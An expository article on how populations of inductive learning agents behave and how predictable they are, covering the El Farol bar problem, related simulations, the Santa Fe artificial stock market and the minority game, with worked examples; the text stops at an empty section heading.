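# How populations of agents that learn by induction behave, and how far their behaviour can be predicted

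## Inductive agents and the meanings of "unpredictable"

An inductive agent is a person or program that forms hypotheses from past observations, acts on the one that has performed best so far, and replaces those that fail. Examples are a commuter who takes the back road because it has been quick lately and a program that sends its jobs to whichever server has answered fastest. Experience tends to improve a single agent's hypotheses in a fixed environment. But when many agents share a road, a market or a server, each one's best hypothesis depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have studied how such groups behave and how much of that behaviour can be forecast. Some now run the same tests on language-model agents, which are programs that choose their actions by querying a large language model. The standard example since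 1994 has been a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico.

### Deduction and induction

Deductive reasoning derives the right action by logic from premises that all parties share. It works well in small problems such as tic-tac-toe, where anyone can find a perfect way to play. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) gave two reasons why it breaks down in complicated problems. The first is that people's reasoning power is limited, so beyond some degree of complication they cannot carry the logic through. A faster computer would ease this difficulty but not the second, which arises only when agents interact. An agent who cannot count on the others to reason perfectly has to guess what they will do, and their choices rest on guesses of their own. The agents then hold beliefs about one another's beliefs and no longer have the shared premises that deduction requires.

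According to Arthur, people look for patterns instead. A chess player recognises an opening, forms a hypothesis about the opponent's plan, works out a few moves on that basis, and drops the hypothesis if the game goes another way. Arthur modelled this by giving each agent a private collection of hypotheses and a running record of how well each one has performed. The agent acts on the most credible hypothesis and keeps the others in reserve. It abandons a hypothesis that worked in the past only after a record of failure has built up, so its beliefs lag behind events.

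This use of "inductive" is wider than the dictionary definition, which covers only inference from particular instances to a general law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls that definition outdated and too narrow, because much of what philosophers now count as induction neither starts from particulars nor ends in laws.

### The bar problem

In Arthur's example, 100 people decide each week, without conferring, whether to go to a bar. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. Each person knows only how many came in past weeks, and goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays home. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) studies a version with AI-based learners, in which the payoff is positive for attending an uncrowded bar, negative for attending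 a crowded one, and zero for staying home. It counts attendance exactly at the threshold as uncrowded, whereas Arthur counts it as crowded. The difference rarely matters except in exact calculations.

To decide whether to go, each person needs a predictor, a rule that uses past attendance to forecast the next figure. Suppose the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people. "The same as last week" gives 35 and "the same as two weeks ago" gives 22, so a person using either rule would go. "Last week's figure mirrored around 50" gives 65 and "the same as five weeks ago" gives 76, so a person using either of these would stay home. All four rules are defensible, and the supply of such rules is practically unlimited. Challet, Marsili and Ottino give a formula for counting them in *Shedding light on El Farol*. By that formula, even the rules that look back only one week number 101 to the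 power 101, which has more than 200 digits.

People cannot use evidence from past weeks to identify one of these rules as correct for everybody. If all 100 people adopt a rule that forecasts 35, all 100 go. If they all adopt one that forecasts 76, nobody goes. Arthur, in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, later compared this to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true. Any expectation that everyone holds makes itself false, so people's expectations are forced to differ.

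Arthur concluded that the problem has no deductively rational solution. The economist Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, objected that the argument rules out only forecasts of a definite number. Everyone can share a forecast stated in probabilities and still be right. In *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, by Farago, Greenwald and Hall, a person gets +1 for going on an uncrowded evening, −1 for going on a crowded one and 0 for staying home. With these payoffs, if everyone thinks an uncrowded evening more likely than not, everyone goes and the bar is crowded, and if everyone thinks it less likely than not, nobody goes and the bar is empty. At exactly even odds, nobody has a reason to prefer either choice, and if people choose at random with suitable probabilities, the odds can in fact be even.

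Zambrano is right about the forecast, but it gives a person little help in deciding. Someone who is indifferent has no positive reason to choose one probability over another, and the even odds hold only if the rest of the town happens to randomise correctly, so the person is again guessing about other people.

### A bar with one seat

Game theorists call any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices a game. The smallest version of the bar has two players, Ana and Ben, and one seat. With the same payoffs as before, Ana's listed first, it looks like this:

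| | Ben goes | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes** | −1, −1 | +1, 0 |
| **Ana stays home** | 0, +1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. "Ana goes, Ben stays home" is one, because Ana would miss a good evening if she stayed in and Ben would have a bad one if he came out. The reverse is another. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which pick actions with fixed probabilities. If Ben goes with probability *q*, Ana's expected payoff from going is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*. This equals the zero she gets at home when *q* is one half, and the same holds for Ben. So if each tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by switching, but both go on a quarter of nights, the seat is empty on another quarter, and each earns zero on average.

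Ana and Ben do well by choosing differently, so theirs is an anti-coordination problem. Drivers choosing a side of the road have the opposite problem, because each gains by matching the rest. If they all expect everyone to keep right, keeping right is the best choice for each of them, and the expectation confirms itself. Thinking alike helps drivers agree, but it does harm at the bar. If Ana and Ben followed the same fixed rule and remembered the same past nights, they would always make the same choice, so either both would go for the one seat or neither would.

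The full-sized bar has the same two sorts of equilibrium. Farago and colleagues, who also count 60 as uncrowded, note that if nobody randomises, exactly 60 people attend in equilibrium and 40 stay at home. Every place is used, but this is unfair because the same 40 people never go. There are more than 10^28 ways to choose the 60, and the rules don't favour any of them. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone goes with a probability of about 0.6. This is fair, but the pleasant and unpleasant evenings nearly cancel out. Farago and colleagues calculate a total payoff of about 0.5 per night, against 47.8 if everyone went with probability 0.5. Going with probability 0.5 is not an equilibrium, because the bar would seldom be crowded and each person would do better by going more often.

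Listing the equilibria does not explain how people would reach one. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, the economist Kets points out that classical game theory assumes players will coordinate on an equilibrium, and even people who face the problem every Thursday may not converge. Kets argues that if attendance does settle into a stable pattern, the people producing it will have to keep differing from one another.

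### The coin-flip benchmark

Judging whether a population has learned anything requires a standard of comparison. The usual one is the result if every agent chose independently at random, with the probability that fills capacity on average. Write *N* for the number of people and *p* for the probability that each one goes. One person adds 1 to attendance with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Means add up, and so do variances when the choices are independent. Attendance therefore has

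mean = *Np*, standard deviation = √(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

For 100 people and *p* = 0.6, mean attendance is 60 and the standard deviation is √24, or about 4.9. Attendance falls between 55 and 65 in roughly three weeks out of four. More than 60 people come in about 46% of weeks, so overload is frequent even though average attendance is exactly 60.

Challet and colleagues regard a mean attendance near 60 as a trivial result because agents with no intelligence can produce it. Volatility, the size of the fluctuations around the mean, is a harder test, and it matters because every empty place and every excess person is waste. If people choose independently and attendance averages 60, its standard deviation cannot exceed 4.9. A larger standard deviation means that people's choices are moving together, as in herding, when many agents make the same choice because they respond alike to the same information.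 A smaller one can arise because people offset one another's choices or because they have fallen into fixed habits, with some always going and others never.

The benchmark also depends on population size. With 10,000 people and 6,000 places, the standard deviation is about 49, less than 1% of average attendance, so random choice wastes proportionally less in a large population. The same is not true of herding, because when people all move together, the swings in attendance grow in proportion to the population.

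### Unpredictable in what sense, for whom, and why

A path forecast gives the outcome of each round, and a distribution forecast gives how often each outcome occurs over many rounds. For 100 coin-flippers, the distribution forecast is excellent but the path forecast is poor, since nothing in the record improves on a guess of 60 for next Thursday. The bar's owner can plan a year's purchases from the distribution forecast, but a customer deciding about tonight needs the path forecast. The distribution can also be easier to predict than the path when nobody flips a coin. In Arthur's working paper of the same year, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem*, individual agents' beliefs never settle down, but the population of beliefs in use converges to a stable pattern.

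Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. The agents in Arthur's computer model contain no randomness, so an outside observer who knew the starting conditions and everyone's predictors could calculate attendance for every week to come. A participant sees only past totals, and more information would not remove a second obstacle, which is that a participant's forecast can affect the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish between prediction from outside a deterministic world and prediction by a part of that world. Suppose a predictor must announce whether a system will output 0 or 1, and the system is built to receive the announcement and do the opposite. A correct prediction P would have to equal not-P, which is impossible however much computing power the predictor has. At the bar, this can happen without anyone trying to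 be contrary. If everyone believes a sign on the door reading "35 tonight", all 100 people will expect an uncrowded bar and go, which makes the sign wrong.

The argument applies only to forecasts that the customers learn about. The same observer could be right if the forecast were kept secret. A single customer could also act on a good private forecast without making it much less accurate, because one person's choice changes attendance by only one.

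Outside observers can also benefit from partial knowledge. Zambrano examined a 10,000-week run of Arthur's program and found that attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, where a random order would give about 5,000. An observer who bet each week that attendance would land on the other side of the median would have won nearly four times in five. The customers could not all have used this pattern, because after a crowded week they would all have expected room, gone, and found the bar full.

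Unpredictability also has different causes, which need different remedies. If the customers flip coins, the cause is chance, and studying the past more closely will not help. If they follow fixed rules, the cause may be sensitivity to small differences. Suppose two runs of the bar are identical except that one early week has 57 visitors in one run and 58 in the other. The extra visitor may change which predictor ranks first for one agent. That agent then goes instead of staying home, which shifts the next total and changes other agents' rankings. Where such differences grow exponentially under fixed rules, the behaviour is chaotic. Better measurement then extends the forecast only a little. If an error doubles every week, measuring ten times more accurately adds just over three weeks. An irregular record is not enough to establish chaos. The mathematician John Casti conjectured that attendance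 in Arthur's model is chaotic. Zambrano's count is evidence against a random order, but it does not measure whether small differences grow.

The remaining cause is a forecast that changes the behaviour it describes, like the sign on the door. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses the old example of wheat growers who believe a forecast of a glut, plant less, and so prevent it. More accurate data cannot fix such a forecast. It helps to keep the forecast private, or to find one that remains true after people react to it.

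### Kinds of evidence

Simulations show what given learning rules can produce, and researchers can rerun them with one thing changed, but the results do not establish whether any real agent learns that way. Exactly solved models also show why volatility rises or falls, but their agents are heavily simplified. Proofs cover whole classes of learners, including ones nobody has built, but hold only under their stated conditions. Laboratory experiments replace assumed rules with the choices of actual people, usually in small groups and over a few hours. Tests of language-model agents likewise use the choices of particular models under particular instructions, and the results may not apply to the next model. Records of deployed systems show behaviour at full scale and with real consequences, but because nobody controlled the conditions, herding is often hard to distinguish from a common response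 to an outside event.

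## Simulations of agents that test and replace hypotheses

Arthur ran a computer experiment on his bar problem, and other researchers have since rerun it with different predictors, different scoring rules and agents that invent hypotheses. In each case a programmer decided which hypotheses the agents could form, so an average attendance near 60 may come from learning or from the list of predictors the programmer supplied.

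### Arthur's experiment

Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, made many copies of each, and gave each of 100 agents a random set, which might contain 6, 12 or 23 predictors. Each agent kept the same set throughout the run. Every week, each agent used its predictor with the best current record and went to the bar if that predictor forecast an attendance below 60. The agents then learned the actual attendance and rescored all their predictors, including the ones they had not used.

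Arthur's article does not give the scoring formula, but Zambrano obtained the original code and printed it. Each predictor has a running error, which the agent updates every week:

new error = λ × old error + (1 − λ) × |forecast − attendance|.

The vertical bars denote the absolute value of the prediction error, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. A λ close to 1 gives the agent a long memory. The agent acts on the predictor with the lowest running error.

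Arthur's sample attendance record ends with 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Take an agent with three predictors and λ = ½, and start the scores three weeks ago, when 56 people came:

| Predictor | Forecasts for the last three weeks | Misses | Running error | Forecast for Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 40, 56, 22 | 16, 34, 13 | 19 | 35 |
| Last week mirrored around 50 | 60, 44, 78 | 4, 22, 43 | 28 | 65 |
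| Same as five weeks ago | 84, 34, 45 | 28, 12, 10 | 15 | 76 |

The mirror rule had the lowest error until last week, when it missed by 43. "Same as five weeks ago" now has the lowest error and forecasts 76, so the agent stays home. Suppose 48 people come. The forecast was 28 too high, so that predictor's error rises to 21.5. "Same as last week" missed by 13, so its error falls to 16, which is now the lowest. It forecasts 48 for the next week, so the agent goes. The other 99 agents make the same calculation with different handfuls of predictors, and their switches between predictors produce the attendance figures that all the agents use for the next round of scores.

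In Arthur's runs, mean attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the predictors that agents were acting on forecast attendance above 60, and the other 60% forecast attendance below it. These proportions held even though agents kept switching predictors. Regular cycles did not last. If attendance peaked every third week, agents with a predictor for three-week cycles would foresee the next peak and stay home, which would flatten it. Arthur got the same results when he varied the types of predictor and the number each agent held.

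The simulation involved no chance after each agent had been assigned its predictors, so restarting it with the same assignments and starting record would give the same results every week.

Attendance "converged to 60" only on average. In Zambrano's rerun of the code over 10,000 weeks, mean attendance was 59.07 and the median was exactly 60, but the standard deviation was 12.8, compared with 4.9 for coin-flippers. Arthur's agents therefore left more places empty, and crowded the bar more severely, than people who ignored the past would have. The spread was so wide that the agents' choices must have been correlated.

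### Why attendance centres on 60

Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. Suppose 70% of the active predictors gave forecasts above 60 for some time. Only 30 people would come each week, which would improve the scores of predictors with forecasts near 30. Agents would switch to those, and attendance would rise again. Arthur noted that this argument would be difficult to make exact. The argument also requires forecasts on both sides of 60, because if every forecast were below 60, all 100 agents would go every week. According to Zambrano, each agent's handful of predictors was varied enough to always give at least one forecast on each side of 60.

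Zambrano supplied some of the missing mathematics by treating forecasts as moves in a game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and loses a point for every unit by which it misses the attendance, which is the number of other players who named a figure below 60. A player minimises its average loss by naming the median of the attendance figures it expects. If all players shared a median clearly below 60, they would all name low figures and attendance would be high, and a median clearly above 60 would have the opposite effect. In equilibrium the median must therefore be at the threshold, where low and high forecasts do equally well. Zambrano proved that it is exactly 60 in every equilibrium and that the mean is within 1 of it, as in the rerun.

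The agents do not know about this equilibrium, but Zambrano showed that choosing the predictor with the lowest running error amounts to choosing the best available reply to a belief built from past attendance, with recent weeks counting most. Game theorists call this kind of learning rule fictitious play. Zambrano used the equivalence to explain why the long-run record resembles an equilibrium.

The rerun's distribution has a similar centre to that of a mixed equilibrium but is much wider. Players in a mixed equilibrium randomise independently, which would limit the standard deviation to about 4.9, whereas the rerun's is 12.8. The rerun also jumps regularly from one side of the median to the other, which is unlike independent choice.

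Challet and colleagues explain the average without any learning. There are 101 possible forecasts from 0 to 100, and 60 of them are below 60. An agent using a rule drawn at random from all possible rules therefore goes to the bar about 59% of the time, and 100 such agents produce an average of about 59 whether or not they look at their scores. Arthur had maintained that the pool of predictors needs no such balance, because learning would restore the right proportions even if many predictors tended to give high forecasts. The two accounts can both be correct, since learning may well compensate for a lopsided pool, but when the pool is balanced, an average near 60 is no evidence of learning. Arthur's article lists only examples of its predictors, so readers cannot tell how much correcting the agents had to do.

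In *El Farol Revisited*, Luş, Aydın and colleagues (2005) varied the threshold and the number of predictors in the pool, up to 76. Their agents kept a predictor for as long as it led to the right decision and otherwise picked a new one at random. Average attendance was near the threshold but equalled it only when the threshold was half the population. It fell short of higher thresholds, such as Arthur's 60 out of 100. When the pool was much smaller than the population, attendance varied more, because groups of agents ended up using the same predictor and making the same choice. Supplying too few predictors therefore builds herding into the model. With a single predictor, everyone would go or nobody would, and the standard deviation for 100 people would reach 50.

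The modeller also has to choose how to score forecasts. If 59 people come, a forecast of 61 is off by 2 and a forecast of 5 is off by 54. Arthur's formula gives the forecast of 61 a better score, although an agent following it would have stayed at home when the bar was not too crowded, and an agent following the forecast of 5 would have gone. Challet and colleagues argue that agents should score predictors by the decisions they lead to. Physicists have since studied the fluctuations in the minority game, a simplified version of the bar model.

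### Agents that invent new predictors

Arthur anticipated the objection that agents with fixed, clumsy predictors might behave differently from agents that could think up better ones, and expected no qualitative change. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, put this to the test. Their agents use autoregressive models, which calculate a forecast as a weighted sum of past attendance figures:

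forecast = |*c* + *a*₁ × last week + *a*₂ × the week before + …|.

A model uses data from the previous one to ten weeks. The program rounds the result and caps it at 100. Each agent starts with ten models whose constant *c* and weights *a* are random numbers between −1 and 1.

Before each Thursday, every agent evolves its ten models for ten generations. In each generation, it makes one altered copy of each model, adding small random amounts to the weights and sometimes lengthening or shortening the model's memory by a week. It tests all twenty models on the past 12 weeks and keeps the ten with the smallest sums of squared errors. After the tenth generation, it acts on the best model.

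Fogel and colleagues ran 300 trials of 982 weeks each. After the first 100 weeks, mean attendance was about 56.3, and no trial settled at 60. The standard deviation in a typical trial was about 17.6, more than three and a half times what coin flips would produce.

When Fogel and colleagues averaged attendance across all 300 trials, the resulting curve was nearly flat, with a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging would produce this effect even if attendance swung widely in every trial, because the mean of 300 unrelated records, each with a standard deviation of 17.6, has a standard deviation of 17.6/√300, which is also about 1. The averaged curve therefore doesn't show the swings that customers met every week.

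Fogel and colleagues' result differs less from Arthur's stable economy than they suggested. Zambrano's rerun shows that attendance in Arthur's program also kept swinging indefinitely, and the standard deviation rose only from 12.8 in his program to 17.6 in theirs. Evolution alone did not account for the change, because the new agents also had a different kind of predictor, a weighted sum of past attendance plus a constant. Challet and colleagues object that such a sum will be systematically wrong unless the weights add up to one. The constant could compensate, but it started between −1 and 1, when forecasts needed to be near 60, so the agents had to evolve to remove a bias that the programmers had built in.

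A footnote in the article reports that Fogel and colleagues tested every trial for chaos and found nothing statistically significant, although the article describes the outcome as "chaos and large oscillations". The test used the record's fractal dimension, a measure of its fine geometric structure. They also found no significant cycles or trends. Chaos in the strict sense is motion under fixed rules, so the term would be hard to apply to this program, which draws random numbers every week. Average attendance can't rule out chaos, because it can equal capacity while attendance moves chaotically.

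### Forecasting with a Markov chain

Fogel and colleagues then summarised the whole system as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. As a two-state example, suppose that attendance had a 79% chance of crossing its median every week, about the rate in Zambrano's rerun, and that nothing earlier mattered. If attendance is high this week, it will be high two weeks later only if it crosses twice or not at all, which has a probability of 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%. The best forecast is right 60% of the time for three weeks ahead and 56% for four. The forecast soon becomes no better than one based on the long-run proportions of high and low weeks.

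The chain for the bar has 101 states, one for each attendance from 0 to 100. Fogel and colleagues used the first 300 trials, from week 101 onwards, to count how often each attendance was followed by each possible attendance the next week. In the resulting table, the row for 35 gives the share of 35-person weeks that were followed by a week with 0 people, with 1, and so on up to 100. Multiplying this table by itself gives the probabilities for two weeks ahead, and further multiplications extend the forecast. After 18 steps all the rows were practically identical, so the starting attendance no longer made a difference to the forecast.

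To check these long-run probabilities, Fogel and colleagues ran 300 new trials and recorded attendance in the last week of each. The frequencies did not differ significantly from the chain's probabilities, and a count of all the new trials' later weeks also agreed with them. The old trials therefore gave a good forecast of the distribution of attendance in the new ones, which became stable even though attendance itself never settled. The forecast included how many nights would be nearly empty or badly overcrowded, but not which ones.

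The match is weaker evidence for the Markov chain itself. Every week except those at the ends of each record enters the table twice, once as the earlier week of a pair and once as the later. The long-run frequencies calculated from the table are therefore almost exactly those in the original record, even if the true process has a much longer memory. The new trials confirm that those frequencies repeat, but they do not test whether last week's figure contains everything useful for forecasting the next one. It probably does not, since the agents themselves use 12 weeks of history. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge the effects of earlier weeks but consider them inessential. That is true for forecasting the distribution, but an observer trying to forecast the path might gain from them.

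### More computation and larger swings

If agents with ten generations of evolution a week do worse than agents with none, the amount of computation may be a cause. In *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort*, Rand and Stonedahl varied the number of generations a week from 0 to 20 and kept the rest of the program the same. Each agent had ten autoregressive models that used data from the previous ten weeks. They ran 30 simulations of 500 weeks at each setting and measured the last 100 weeks.

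Average attendance was 57.69 without evolution and 56.52 with ten generations a week, close to what Fogel and colleagues had found with a somewhat different evolutionary method. As computation increased, average attendance tended to fall and the standard deviation tended to rise. Rand and Stonedahl counted everyone present as satisfied when the bar was uncrowded and nobody as satisfied when it was crowded. The number of satisfied visitors fell more clearly than average attendance did.

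The number of satisfied visitors is a better measure than average attendance. Rand and Stonedahl describe a bar as underused when each customer goes with probability 0.5, because only 50 come on average. But by the payoffs that Farago and colleagues calculated, about 49 of those 50 are satisfied on an average night. When everyone goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is the ideal 60, but only about 30 visitors are satisfied. A fall in average attendance from 57.69 to 56.52 is therefore not a loss in itself. The larger swings in attendance are more likely to have caused the harm.

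Rand and Stonedahl suggest that more computation makes the agents more alike. All of them fit their models to the same few weeks, and the harder each one searches, the closer its best model may come to everyone else's. Agents that search less would stop at different imperfect models and so make different choices. Greater similarity among agents that search more would explain both the larger swings and the smaller number of satisfied visitors, but Rand and Stonedahl had not yet measured how similar the models were. They also could not fully exclude the possibility that the total amount of evolution over a run matters rather than the amount per week, though their first checks gave evidence against it.

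Extra computation may still help an individual agent, because a better forecast benefits a single customer as long as the others do not make the same improvement. The experiment gave every agent the same extra computation at the same time, so it measures only the effect of all of them improving together.

### A stock market with slow and fast learners

A shared forecast makes itself wrong at the bar, but in a stock market it can also make itself right, because traders who expect a price to rise will buy and push it up. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes a simulated market built at the Santa Fe Institute to find out which hypotheses survive there. Each of 25 traders divides its money between a bond with fixed interest and a stock with a fluctuating dividend. The program sets the stock's price so that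 the traders' total demand equals the number of shares.

Each trader has 100 predictors, each combining a condition with a forecasting formula. For example, if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend, a predictor might forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. Fundamental conditions compare the price with the dividend, while technical conditions depend only on trends in past prices. A predictor can also ignore any of these conditions. Traders act on the most accurate of the predictors whose conditions match the current market. From time to time, a genetic algorithm discards each trader's worst predictors and makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones.

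The main experiment varied how often traders revised their predictors. When they did so every 1,000 periods on average, the price converged to its rational-expectations value, the price that would result if all traders shared the same forecast and that forecast was right on average. Few shares changed hands, and technical conditions fell out of use. With revision every 250 periods, technical conditions spread and remained in use, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, and trading volume was about three times as high. The two sets of runs also differed in some other learning settings, but Arthur and colleagues report materially the same results when they changed only the frequency of revision.

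The standard deviation of returns was 2.10 in both regimes, but excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme changes are compared with a bell curve, rose from 0.01 with slow revision to 0.34 with fast revision. Arthur and colleagues attribute the faster market's turbulence to mutual reinforcement. If several traders happen to adopt predictors that forecast a continued rise, their buying makes those predictors accurate, and other traders adopt them. With slow revision, such groups do not become established against the majority.

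In an early trial, Arthur and colleagues also saved the predictors of successful traders and put those traders back into the market much later. The traders then did worse than average, because the market had changed and their hypotheses no longer suited it.

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, traced the spread of technical conditions to a fault in the program. When the genetic algorithm altered an entry in a predictor's list of conditions, an ignored condition came into use with probability 2/3. A condition already in use stayed in use with probability only 1/3. If a fraction *P* of the conditions was in use before the alteration, the fraction afterwards was

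*P*/3 + 2(1 − *P*)/3 = (2 − *P*)/3.

This leaves the fraction unchanged only when *P* is one half. The traders used a much smaller fraction of the conditions, so each alteration tended to add more, whether or not they improved the forecasts. Traders who revised more often gained more conditions this way, and the increase looked like a growing preference for technical trading.

Ehrentreich replaced the faulty step with a nearly neutral one and added a check that removed contradictory conditions. With the original, irregular dividend, traders then gave up all conditions, technical and fundamental, at every speed of revision, and ended up using only the latest price and dividend. They could still use conditions, because when Ehrentreich gave the stock a dividend with a regular pattern, they did so and forecast better.

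The effect of learning speed remained after the correction but was weaker. With revision every 250 periods, excess kurtosis was 0.001, compared with 0.320 in a published version of the uncorrected market. With revision every 20 periods, it was still only 0.05. It reached about 9 when traders revised every period, the only setting in which every run showed the clustering of calm and volatile periods typical of real markets. Faster learners earned more than slower ones, but only until the price first came close to its equilibrium. The corrected market therefore supports the claim that very fast revision can destabilise prices, but not the original boundary between the two regimes or the explanation that technical trading was the cause.

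LeBaron, who helped build the original market, accepted in a review of Ehrentreich's later book that the technical-trading result was sensitive to this part of the program. LeBaron also noted that technical predictors in the corrected version sometimes had smaller errors than the alternatives, so traders may have lost them partly through genetic drift, the random loss of variants that selection neither favours nor removes. In noisy financial data, a good hypothesis scores only slightly better than a useless one, and it takes a long record to tell them apart. Agents can then keep replacing their hypotheses indefinitely without improving on them.

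## The minority game: an exactly solved population of inductive agents

Simulations of the bar leave it unclear how much of the swing in attendance comes from learning and how much from the predictors the programmer supplied. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, the physicists Challet and Zhang replaced the bar with a simpler game in which every rule an agent could use can be listed. Their minority game became a standard model, and physicists worked out much of its behaviour mathematically. Others have since had language-model agents play it. A related game with many options is known as the Kolkata restaurant problem.

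### The rules

An odd number *N* of agents each choose side 0 or side 1, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. The public record shows which side won each round but not by how much. Agents look only at the last *m* winners. With *m* = 2 there are four possible histories: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the older result first.

A strategy is a lookup table that gives a side for every history. It has 2^*m* rows, and each row can hold 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible tables for *m* = 2, 256 for *m* = 3 and more than four billion for *m* = 5. Each agent starts with a few randomly chosen tables, usually two, and keeps them throughout the game. After every round, the agent gives a virtual point to each of its tables that had the winning side for that round's history, including tables it did not use. It then plays the table with the most points, choosing at random if there is a tie.

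Take an agent with these two tables:

| Last two winners | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that side 1 won the last two rounds and side 0 wins the next four:

| Round | Last two winners | Table A | Table B | Winner | Points afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
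| 3 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |

The agent follows Table A in rounds 2 and 3 and loses both times. By round 5 Table B is ahead, so the agent switches to it and chooses side 0. Table B's point in round 3 was for a choice the agent never made. The agent awarded that point by assuming that side 0 would still have won if the agent had joined it. This assumption turns out to hurt the agents' performance, even though it seems a harmless approximation when there are 101 of them.

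### Volatility and predictability

Let *D* be the number of agents on side 1 minus the number on side 0. The best possible split has *D* = 1 or −1 and produces (*N* − 1)/2 winners, and every wider split produces fewer. Volatility σ² is the average of *D*² over many rounds. Each coin-flipper adds 1 to σ², so the coin-flip benchmark is σ²/*N* = 1. Some papers instead count the agents on one side, which divides the variance by four (Hart and Johnson, *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*). On that measure, 101 coin-flippers have a standard deviation of about 5.0.

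Predictability, *H*, measures how far the public record helps in guessing the outcome:

*H* = average over all histories of (mean *D* after that history)².

If side 1 averages six more agents than side 0 when the last two winners were 01, an agent who sees 01 should choose side 0. If the average difference between the sides is zero after every history, *H* is zero and agents can't use past winners to choose a side in this way.

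Swings can be large even when predictability is zero. Suppose *D* alternates between +51 and −51 each time 01 comes up. Its mean for 01 is zero, so 01 adds nothing to *H*, but it adds a lot to the volatility.

### The transition

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 agents with two tables each, in 32 runs of 10,000 rounds for every memory length. When memories were short, volatility was far above the coin-flip benchmark and differed widely from run to run. It reached a minimum below the benchmark at *m* = 6 and then rose slowly back towards it. When they varied the population from 11 to 1,001, the results for σ²/*N* fell close to a single curve that depended only on

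α = 2^*m* / *N*,

the number of possible histories per agent. They placed the minimum near α = 0.5. The exact solution by Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, puts the critical value for a very large population at 0.3374.

| α | Predictability *H* | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 0.3374 | Zero | Far above coin flips |
| Just below 0.3374 | Zero | Below coin flips |
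| At 0.3374 | Reaches zero | Lowest |
| Above 0.3374 | Positive | Below coin flips, approaching them as α grows |

At the critical value, the solution gives σ²/*N* = (1 − *Q*)/2, where *Q* is 1 if every agent always uses the same table and 0 if every agent uses both equally often. *Q* is about 0.77, so σ²/*N* is about 0.11. The typical swing is about a third of what agents choosing by coin flip would produce, although no agent is trying to help the others.

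Arthur's argument that errors correct themselves applies here to each history separately. If side 0 tends to win after the history 01, agents switch to tables with a 0 in that row, which pushes the mean of *D* after that history towards zero. Removing all predictability requires this mean to be zero after every history, which sets 2^*m* conditions. Each agent can adjust one quantity, the share of rounds in which it uses Table A rather than Table B, so the population can meet all the conditions only if it is large enough relative to the number of histories.

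The critical value is about 0.34, rather than the value of 1 (as many agents as histories) that this might suggest. The formulas imply that about two-thirds of the agents near the critical value are "frozen", meaning that they never switch tables, and that the remaining third are equal in number to the histories.

A game with 101 agents and *m* = 5 lies just below the threshold, at α = 0.317. Savit and colleagues found that these agents wasted fewer places than agents choosing at random would, yet after each of the 32 possible histories the two sides were equally likely to win. The record therefore could not help an agent predict the winning side, but an analyst can still estimate the size of the swings from the rules, the number of agents and their memory length, without knowing which tables each agent holds.

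### What the agents fail to minimise

Agents in the minority game drive down *H*, but their combined losses depend on σ². This mismatch arises because the virtual points assume that an agent's own choice does not affect the result. If agents instead credit each table with what it would have earned had they played it, they drive down σ² and reach a Nash equilibrium with much lower volatility. The correction to each score is small, of relative size 1/√*N*, but it only ever lowers the scores of tables not in use, so its effects accumulate. According to the exact solution, even a tiny bonus for the table in use lowers volatility by a definite amount when α is below the critical value.

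In that equilibrium every agent keeps to one table, and the record settles into a cycle through only a few of the possible histories. An observer could then forecast the path perfectly, but no agent could use the same forecast to gain by changing tables, because this is a Nash equilibrium.

The exact solution assumes a very large population and draws the history at random each round instead of taking it from the real record. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* adds that *H* is not an exact Lyapunov function, so the learning process can increase it. Below the critical value, the final state also depends on the starting scores, and volatility depends on how sharply agents respond to the scores. Agents that favour the better table without always choosing it produce smaller swings.

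Hart and Johnson reject the label "phase transition" because volatility never reaches zero at any finite memory length. Their objection does not affect the main result, because the quantity that reaches zero at the critical value is *H*, not volatility.

### Crowds and anti-crowds

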